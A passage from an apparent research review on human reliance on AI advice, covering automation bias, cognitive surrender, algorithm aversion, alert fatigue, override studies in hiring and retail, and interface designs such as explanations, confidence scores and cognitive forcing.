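These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it must have been right in about 62% of the flawed cases to average 76.1% overall. That is 29 points lower than the first group. If only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT were affected, the error would have changed their diagnosis from right to wrong in about 41% of flawed cases (29 ÷ 0.7). This rough estimate from a small trial suggests that the doctors were far from following everything they read.

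The trial can't show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice, because both groups had ChatGPT. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the second group not getting good advice in three cases. Another randomised study did have a baseline without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians deciding between pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were right 73% of the time on their own, and were less accurate with a systematically biased model. Two-thirds of them had not known that a model could be biased in this way.

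### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave people seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

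The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no chatbot. The second, with 485, gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

| Experiment | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
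|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which someone hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the task.

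The figure of 80% needs careful reading, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, a fall of 14.3 points, and they had consulted it on 52.8% of those. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, its incremental effect on them was:

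right answers lost per consultation = 14.3 ÷ 52.8 = 27%

People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they asked for, but they would otherwise have found the right answer in only about 27 of those 80 cases. In the other 53 or so, the wrong answer probably confirmed a mistake they would have made anyway, which is a weaker kind of surrender than giving up their own correct reasoning.

The experiments also don't show how carefully people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. A person who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation.

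Time pressure did not make people follow wrong answers more often. But people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one when they had only 30 seconds, so rejecting it helped them less.

The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid to be accurate.

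### When it pays not to check

Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Even someone who could catch the system's mistakes may do better not to look for them. The value of checking a suggestion is:

value of checking = chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss if it gets through

An employee might approve invoices that a model has coded for her. The model is wrong 2% of the time, she catches 80% of its errors when she checks, and an error that gets through costs her about $100 in time and trouble. Checking an invoice is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $100, or $1.60. If checking takes $2 worth of her time, she is better off approving the invoice unread.

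Her employer may prefer that she check. If each error costs the company $1,000, checking is worth $16, eight times what it costs. Skipping the check is still reasonable for the employee, because she bears only a tenth of the loss but does all of the checking, and telling her to be more careful won't change how the loss and the work are divided.

More errors can get through with a better model. At an error rate of 3%, checking is worth $2.40 to the employee, so she checks. Of every 1,000 invoices, 30 are wrong and she catches 24, so six errors get through. When the error rate falls to 2%, she stops checking and all 20 errors get through. The company's losses more than triple, although a test of the model's accuracy alone would show an improvement.

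If this argument is right, people will check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them and when they know that mistakes are common. Consistent with this, payment and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42% in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Because the two were combined, the experiment can't show which one mattered. In Skitka's simulator, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often also followed fewer of them.

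More than half of the paid participants still followed the wrong answers, but this may have been reasonable too. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and paid participants solved 64% of puzzles when they had no chatbot. Working out an answer was therefore worth about 6.4 cents (0.5 × 0.64 × 20 cents), plus the chance of a lottery prize. Someone who values her time at $10 an hour would spend only about 23 seconds on a puzzle to earn 6.4 cents.

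Skitka's students are harder to explain. They knew enough to reject the wrong instructions, and they could check by glancing at another part of the screen. On average they believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong (the true figure was about 6%), yet they followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. Even a glance might not have been worth the effort if they lost nothing by making a mistake. But weighing effort against loss can explain any result if we're free to choose the value of each, so a proper test would have to measure both.

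The effort of checking can explain why people don't look for errors in a model's suggestions. That explanation fails most clearly when people give up right answers they already have. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment, people who had already given a right answer switched to the model's wrong one about 30% of the time. Switching saved them no effort, because they had already done the work. They may have reasonably believed that the model knew better, but then they were mistaken about its accuracy, not trying to save time.

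### Expertise and experience

Experience gave the radiologists partial protection:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three groups had only 27 people in total, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

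General reasoning ability may also help people resist wrong suggestions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. In the second, trust still predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but intelligence did not. Knowing about AI isn't enough to prevent the problem, since the doctors in Pakistan had all had 20 hours of training.

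Experience may protect people less against errors of omission. A specialist who sees a wrong diagnosis can compare it with her own, but nothing prompts her to do so when no alert appears. In one study by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to these errors. They may have learned from years of working with reliable equipment that there is usually no problem when there is no warning.

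## Why people reject correct suggestions

Users also do worse when they reject correct suggestions. This mistake accounted for most of the gap in accuracy between the Seoul clinicians and their model. People may reject good advice because they have seen the model make mistakes, prefer their own judgement, or have stopped reading its suggestions. But sometimes a user has information the model lacks and is right to override it.

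### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reluctance its name. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well past students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

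Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate. This happened in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including one in which they chose between the model and another person. In three of the four, it happened even among people who had seen the model beat the human. But the effect could be modest. In the largest experiment, among people who thought the model was likelier than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those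 who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

That experiment used a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. People with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six, so some loss of confidence in the model was justified. But they also expected a person to get about 17 exactly right, when the true figure was about two, and seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

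People who saw both sets of results correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, but they put the model's at 6.5 when it was 4.4. On average, they knew that the model was better but underestimated by how much. Across all five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

People in these experiments accepted or rejected the model as a whole, which is more like deciding whether to use a tool than judging one suggestion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly.

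### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, and let them guess again. The advice was 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those people's guesses.

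The average weight of advice was 0.45 for people who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for people who thought it came from humans. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

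People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, people learned that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier guesses, while the human advice came from one person. On average, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. Logg and colleagues argue that one stranger's guess deserves a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 guesses deserves a weight of 1. By that standard, people underweighted the algorithm's advice by 0.66 and the person's by about 0.26.

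### Feedback, expertise and the kind of task

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw how accurate the algorithm had been. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Both papers therefore suggest that people are often willing to use a model at first, and the 2015 paper shows that some become unwilling after seeing its mistakes.

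Feedback showing that an algorithm makes mistakes doesn't always cause aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues expected aversion when they showed people that an algorithm was good but imperfect. In two preregistered studies, people still gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a human. The size of the mistakes may matter, since *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappears as the AI errors shown in the feedback get smaller.

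People's willingness to use a model also depends on how obvious its mistakes are. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman compared errors that were equally wrong but differed in how easy they were to spot. People avoided both a predictive model and a language model more after blatant errors. They responded in much the same way to a human adviser who had made a blatant mistake. A product can therefore lose its users' confidence over a few blatant errors even if its average accuracy is excellent.

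People are also more willing to choose an algorithm over someone else's judgement than over their own. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may be a high opinion of one's own judgement. Users of most workplace software choose between its suggestions and their own judgement, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to their behaviour.

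Expertise can make people less willing to take advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, two of them about world events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the accuracy comparison covers only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. On three different forecasts, the professionals might have done better by ignoring the advice.

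Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. Their results tables, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, give the average effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

| Results included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All | −0.21 |
| Human was an expert | −0.27 |
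| Human was not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performed equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performed better | −0.11 |
| 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

The effects for comparisons with non-experts and for better-performing AI are too close to zero to distinguish from no preference. This helps explain why Logg and colleagues, who compared the algorithm with ordinary people, found appreciation. About four-fifths of the 440 results compare AI with an expert, so the overall average mostly reflects that harder comparison. Individual results also vary so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to strong appreciation (0.78). The publications run only to 2023, so the results don't cover how people respond to current models.

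The type of task also matters. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer doesn't meet the second, because patients want a doctor to consider their particular case even if the AI is just as accurate.

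People may also rate AI advice highly and still not take it. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people judged human and AI advice about equally good when only evaluating it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. Peng, Sun and Feng (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found a similar gap between people's neutral opinions of AI and their choices.

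### Alert fatigue

A person can also reject a correct suggestion without evaluating it. In hospitals, the usual explanation is alert fatigue. Suppose one alert in 100 matters and each takes 15 seconds to read. A doctor then spends 25 minutes reading alerts for every one that matters. If she dismisses them all unread to save time, she misses the one she needed. Removing 80 of the 99 useless alerts would cut the reading time to five minutes.

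*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians, whose software issued reminders about recommended care. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, clinicians who accepted 50% of reminders at one per visit would accept 35% at two and about 25% at three. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

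The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may also give clinicians good reasons to postpone some of them. It didn't find that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that repeated reminders reduced acceptance more than familiarity with the alert did. But *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that doctors gradually responded less to alerts asking them to consider patients for a research study. Doctors may tire faster of alerts that create extra work without helping them care for the current patient.

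In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), Robert Wachter describes a teenager at a San Francisco hospital who received 38½ antibiotic tablets when his doctor had meant to order one. The boy had a seizure but survived. The software had warned the doctor and a pharmacist about the dose, but both dismissed the warning. They were used to dismissing warnings, and this one looked much like those for trivial overdoses.

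Alerts can be useful even when clinicians often don't follow them. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 randomised trials of software that supports kidney disease care. Clinicians' compliance ranged from 17% to 74%, and the review attributes low compliance to alert fatigue, lack of time and confusion about how the systems worked. In one of the trials, care matched the software's recommendation in 49.9% of cases with the alerts and 34.6% without them. The alerts apparently changed care in about 15 of every 100 cases, even though clinicians didn't follow half of the recommendations.

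### Hiring, stocking shops and marking down clothes

In business, researchers can sometimes measure the effects of overrides. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than those hired without it, which matters in jobs where many people leave within months.

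Managers sometimes made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar pools of applicants. If managers had been using good judgement about things the test missed, more exceptions should have led to better hires. Some green applicants whom managers had passed over got jobs later, and they stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

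A manager might sensibly hire someone likely to leave sooner if that person would be more productive, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the output data they had. Their result is an average across exceptions. Some exceptions were probably good decisions, but managers made too many bad ones for the good ones to show in the average.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer where merchants could override software recommendations about what to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it for established and declining products but raised it for products in their growth stage.

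This pattern makes sense if the software learns from past sales. A new part has little sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are becoming popular can add information that the data lack. For a part that has sold for ten years, the merchant's hunch is more likely to repeat what the data already show or to contradict them without good reason. A company could allow overrides for new products and require a reason for overrides on older ones.

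The clothing chain Zara uses software to recommend markdowns in its clearance sales. An earlier field test by Felipe Caro and Jérémie Gallien found that the software's pricing method raised clearance revenue by about 6%, but managers were free to set other prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used records from seven clearance campaigns to study when managers departed from the recommendations.

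Managers followed the recommendation more often when the software predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. The researchers attribute this to stock and sales being easier for managers to see than revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At €40 it would sell 60 and take €2,400, and at €20 it would sell all 100 and take €2,000. The higher price earns €400 more but leaves 40 coats unsold, which a manager may see as a failure.

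Managers of Zara's own stores were also more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency the other way. Two changes that drew managers' attention to revenue increased both their use of the recommendations and overall revenue. This suggests that many managers had been pursuing a different goal from the software's, not just distrusting its calculations.

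Because of the selective labels problem, the Zara records can't show which individual overrides led to better results. Of the three, the car parts experiment provides the clearest evidence that overriding can help.

### When the user knows something the model doesn't

The best argument for letting people override a model is that they may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model doesn't use. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is.

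People can persuade themselves that almost any case is special. A recruiter who overrides a test because an applicant seemed confident may think she has noticed a decisive fact that the test missed, but confidence in an interview may be a poor predictor of how long someone will stay. Private information justifies an override only if it predicts the result and isn't already reflected in the model's suggestion.

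People also struggle to give good private information the right weight. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people with private information weigh AI advice naively. They settle on much the same compromise between the model's number and their own as they would without that information.

For example, a café manager might always order an amount halfway between her own estimate and the software's. On an ordinary day, she expects to sell 80 sandwiches and the software predicts 100, which turns out to be right. She orders 90 and runs out. On the day of a street festival that the software has no data about, she correctly expects to sell 300, and the software still predicts 100. She orders 200 and runs out again. She would have done better to follow the software on the first day and ignore it on the second.

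Some people may hesitate because a suggestion comes from an AI, rather than because they know something it doesn't. In two experiments on clinical decisions, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people generally took longer to evaluate advice from AI than advice from a human. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they needed more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. In one experiment, they also agreed with it less often on difficult cases, where help might be most useful.

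### Testing whether overrides help

Comparing the results of cases where users followed the model with those where they overrode it can mislead, because users choose which cases to override, just as the customer-support agents chose which suggestions to follow. Users may override the model mostly when a product is new or a patient is unusually ill, and such cases tend to turn out worse whatever anyone does. This would make overriding look worse than it is. The bias can reverse if users mostly override the model in easy cases, where they feel sure of themselves.

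Forecasts are easier to check, because analysts can compare the software's forecast and the manager's revision with the same result. If the software predicts sales of 100, the manager changes it to 140 and customers want 130, her error is 10 and the software's is 30. But if she had stocked only 110, the shop would have sold out and nobody would know that customers wanted 130. She may also create the extra sales she predicted by ordering 140 and putting them by the door.

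For prices, hiring and treatments, only the chosen option produces a result. The best solution is to let users make their overrides as usual, then choose at random which ones take effect. Suppose a retailer's staff follow the software's recommendation for 800 products and override it for 200. The company carries out half of the overrides and restores the software's recommendation for the other half:

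| Products | Number | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the recommendation | 800 | £50 |
| Staff overrode it, and the override took effect | 100 | £35 |
| Staff overrode it, but the recommendation took effect | 100 | £30 |

The second and third rows give a fair comparison, and they suggest that overriding the software gains £5 per product. The first two rows suggest a loss of £15 because staff were overriding the software on less profitable products.

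A gain of £5 could easily be luck. If profits typically vary by about £40 from one product to another, the company would need roughly 1,000 overrides in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. It would need still more to find out which kinds of override help. It should also choose those kinds in advance, because if it tries enough of them, some will look profitable by chance.

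Randomising can also change what staff do, because those who learn that half of their overrides are discarded may stop making them or ask for bigger changes than they want. If a merchant adds a second brand of brake pads, it may take sales from the first, so the company should measure the profit of the whole range. Nobody should restore a recommendation at random where an override may be protecting someone from serious harm. A hospital could instead ask experts to review a random sample of overrides without telling them which option the doctor chose, though they would need to see any information the doctor had that the software lacked.

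## Interface changes that help people tell good suggestions from bad

Designers can add an explanation or a confidence score to a suggestion, or hide the suggestion until the user has given her own answer. Such a change can make people more or less willing to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. It can also improve their discrimination, so that they accept right suggestions more often relative to wrong ones. If the model is usually right, both greater willingness to accept suggestions and better discrimination can raise accuracy.

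Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two effects:

discrimination (d′) = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)

The function z expresses a share as a number of standard deviations above or below 50%, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Suppose people accept 50% of right suggestions and 16% of wrong ones, and after a redesign they accept 84% and 50%. Their discrimination is about 1 both times. But if there are two possible answers and the model is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 57% to 77%.

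### Splitting advice by type of evidence

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw a model's overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the written specifications, and some saw explanations. The shares below come from the published counts.

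| What people saw | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.30 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.23 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.32 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

People who saw everything were 5.1 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the overall verdict. They also accepted more of the verdicts (74% versus 65%), and with this model, accepting that many more at random would have added about 4.6 points. The differences in d′ are small enough to be due to chance. Accepting every verdict would have given 75% accuracy, which is higher than any group achieved.

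Showing people the separate verdicts had an effect only when those verdicts agreed with each other. It then raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 71% to 80%, and of wrong ones from 63% to 75%. When the separate verdicts disagreed, people accepted about 69% of right overall verdicts and 53% of wrong ones, whether or not they saw the separate verdicts. People treated agreement as evidence that the overall verdict was right, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether the separate verdicts agreed or not.

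The two separate verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The experiment deliberately excluded disagreements between them, though in a real product these might be a useful warning. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for reliability, but they haven't tested either idea.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

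The law school test that Guo and colleagues reanalysed was one of three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In the other two, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. Everyone who had the model's help saw its confidence in its answer, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

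On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with the highlights as well. Accuracy was similar overall, but the highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since a review could only be positive or negative, people must have accepted more of the model's suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Explanations had the same two effects on accuracy in the law school test.

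On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes on those reviews, so they learned to be wary of it. Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy either. But in the beer task, 70% of people who saw the best-liked version called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. A company that asked its users which version they preferred could choose one that didn't help them.

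Other studies disagree about whether people rely on a model more appropriately when an explanation shows them which parts of the input influenced it. Schemmer and colleagues list five such studies. The explanations helped in two, did harm in two and made no difference in one.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) attribute the mixed results to the difficulty of checking answers. They argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, highlighting the favourable words in a beer review doesn't rule out a damning last sentence. Checking an argument for an answer in the law school test requires a person to do much of the reasoning herself.

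Mazes are much easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. They saw suggestions that were right 80% of the time, and some also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

People followed fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) when they could see the path. On smaller mazes the path made no clear difference, perhaps because people could solve them without it. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") didn't help even on the largest mazes, because checking the words against the maze took too much work. In a small follow-up, the software coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong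 suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on wrong suggestions and didn't analyse how often people accepted right ones. But overall accuracy on the largest mazes also rose, so the drawn path must have prevented more mistakes than it caused, even if it made people reject some right suggestions. The maze results support Fok and Weld's argument, but in real products a wrong explanation seldom has such an obvious flaw. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave confident explanations for its wrong answers, and most people who read them followed the answers.

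### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 90 of every 100 suggestions marked 90% should be right. A model that marks every suggestion 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which suggestions to reject. For that, the scores also have to be higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones.

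In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026), 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, they saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right. They called a label calibrated if a right suggestion had high confidence or a wrong one had low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after suggestions with calibrated labels and by 2 points after those with miscalibrated labels.

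Calibration normally describes a set of scores, not a single answer, so Fregosi and colleagues in effect compared helpful labels with misleading ones. Someone who followed every confident suggestion and ignored every doubtful one, without thinking about the puzzles, would do well with helpful labels and badly with misleading ones. People behaved somewhat like this. The table compares how often they made each mistake with how often they avoided it, as an odds ratio. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common.

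| Confidence label | Giving up a right answer for a wrong suggestion | Keeping a wrong answer despite a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Labels showing low confidence made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also led them to reject correct ones far more often than accept them. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each kind of label appeared on different puzzles and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order.

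A model's confidence scores may need correcting before a company shows them to users. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw scores were poorly calibrated and corrected them before the experiment. In the beer task, people who saw the suggestions with corrected scores did better than the model alone (84%) or people alone (82%). However, nobody saw suggestions without scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed.

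### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can rely on a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it on a task in which people looked at photographs of meals, found the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated model made suggestions, and it identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Depending on the version, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The researchers compared these versions with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

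| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right suggestions | about 72% | about 67% |
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% |

The first row is an estimate from the other figures. For example, (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 gives 72%. On these figures, cognitive forcing improved discrimination, from a d′ of about 0.2 to about 0.5. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected a few more of the right suggestions, which outnumbered the wrong ones three to one. When the model was wrong, people with cognitive forcing were still much less accurate (27%) than people with no model (49%).

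Cognitive forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points when suggestions were right and raised it by 19 when they were wrong, so it becomes less useful as the model improves. If those effects stayed the same, it would lower overall accuracy for any model that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. For a model that was wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by nearly four points. Cognitive forcing could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion did far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a request to delete files.

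Cognitive forcing also takes time. A person who received 100 suggestions a day and waited 30 seconds for each would spend 50 minutes waiting. People rated the cognitive forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted the system slightly less and wanted to use it slightly less, but these differences were not significant. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so high satisfaction could be a bad sign.

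Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested gentler versions with a more accurate model. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the model was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, people could press a key to see the model's answer, which they did for 27% of the pairs. Compared with when the answer was always visible, they were slightly less accurate on pairs the model got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, though the latter difference could be chance. Overall accuracy was about the same.

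In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the model's answer only if it differed from theirs. The published percentages imply that they then switched to the model's answer in about 59% of cases when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. They distinguished well between right and wrong answers, but this version gives no warning when the person and the model make the same mistake. Final answers matched the model's on 96% of the pairs it got right and 38% of those it got wrong, compared with 94% and 28% when its answer was always visible. Overall accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from the 92.3% when the model's answer was always visible.

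A practical advantage of this design is that people saw the model's answer for only about 15% of the pairs. But they had to answer every question themselves first, so the design wouldn't suit a product meant to save them that work.

### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it slightly. This finding is mainly about willingness to accept the algorithm's output. Someone who would otherwise ignore the algorithm stays close to its answer, which improves her results if the algorithm is more accurate than she is. But being able to adjust an answer doesn't help her recognise which answers need adjusting.

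A limit on adjustments restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose the café manager can change the software's order by at most five sandwiches. On the ordinary day, when customers want 100, she orders 95 instead of 90, so the limit helps. On the day of the festival, when they want 300, she can order only 105 instead of the 200 she would have chosen. Tight limits therefore work best where users seldom have information the model lacks, as with the car parts retailer's older products.

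### Keeping the person's judgement separate from the model's

A company can also avoid giving advice altogether. In the method that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's answer. If there are two possible answers and everyone's errors are independent, the method's accuracy is:

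accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is a person's accuracy and a is the model's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and the third covers cases where only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. With people who are 70% accurate and a model that is 80% accurate, the combined accuracy is about 83%, higher than either alone. In practice the gain is smaller, because people and models often get the same cases wrong.

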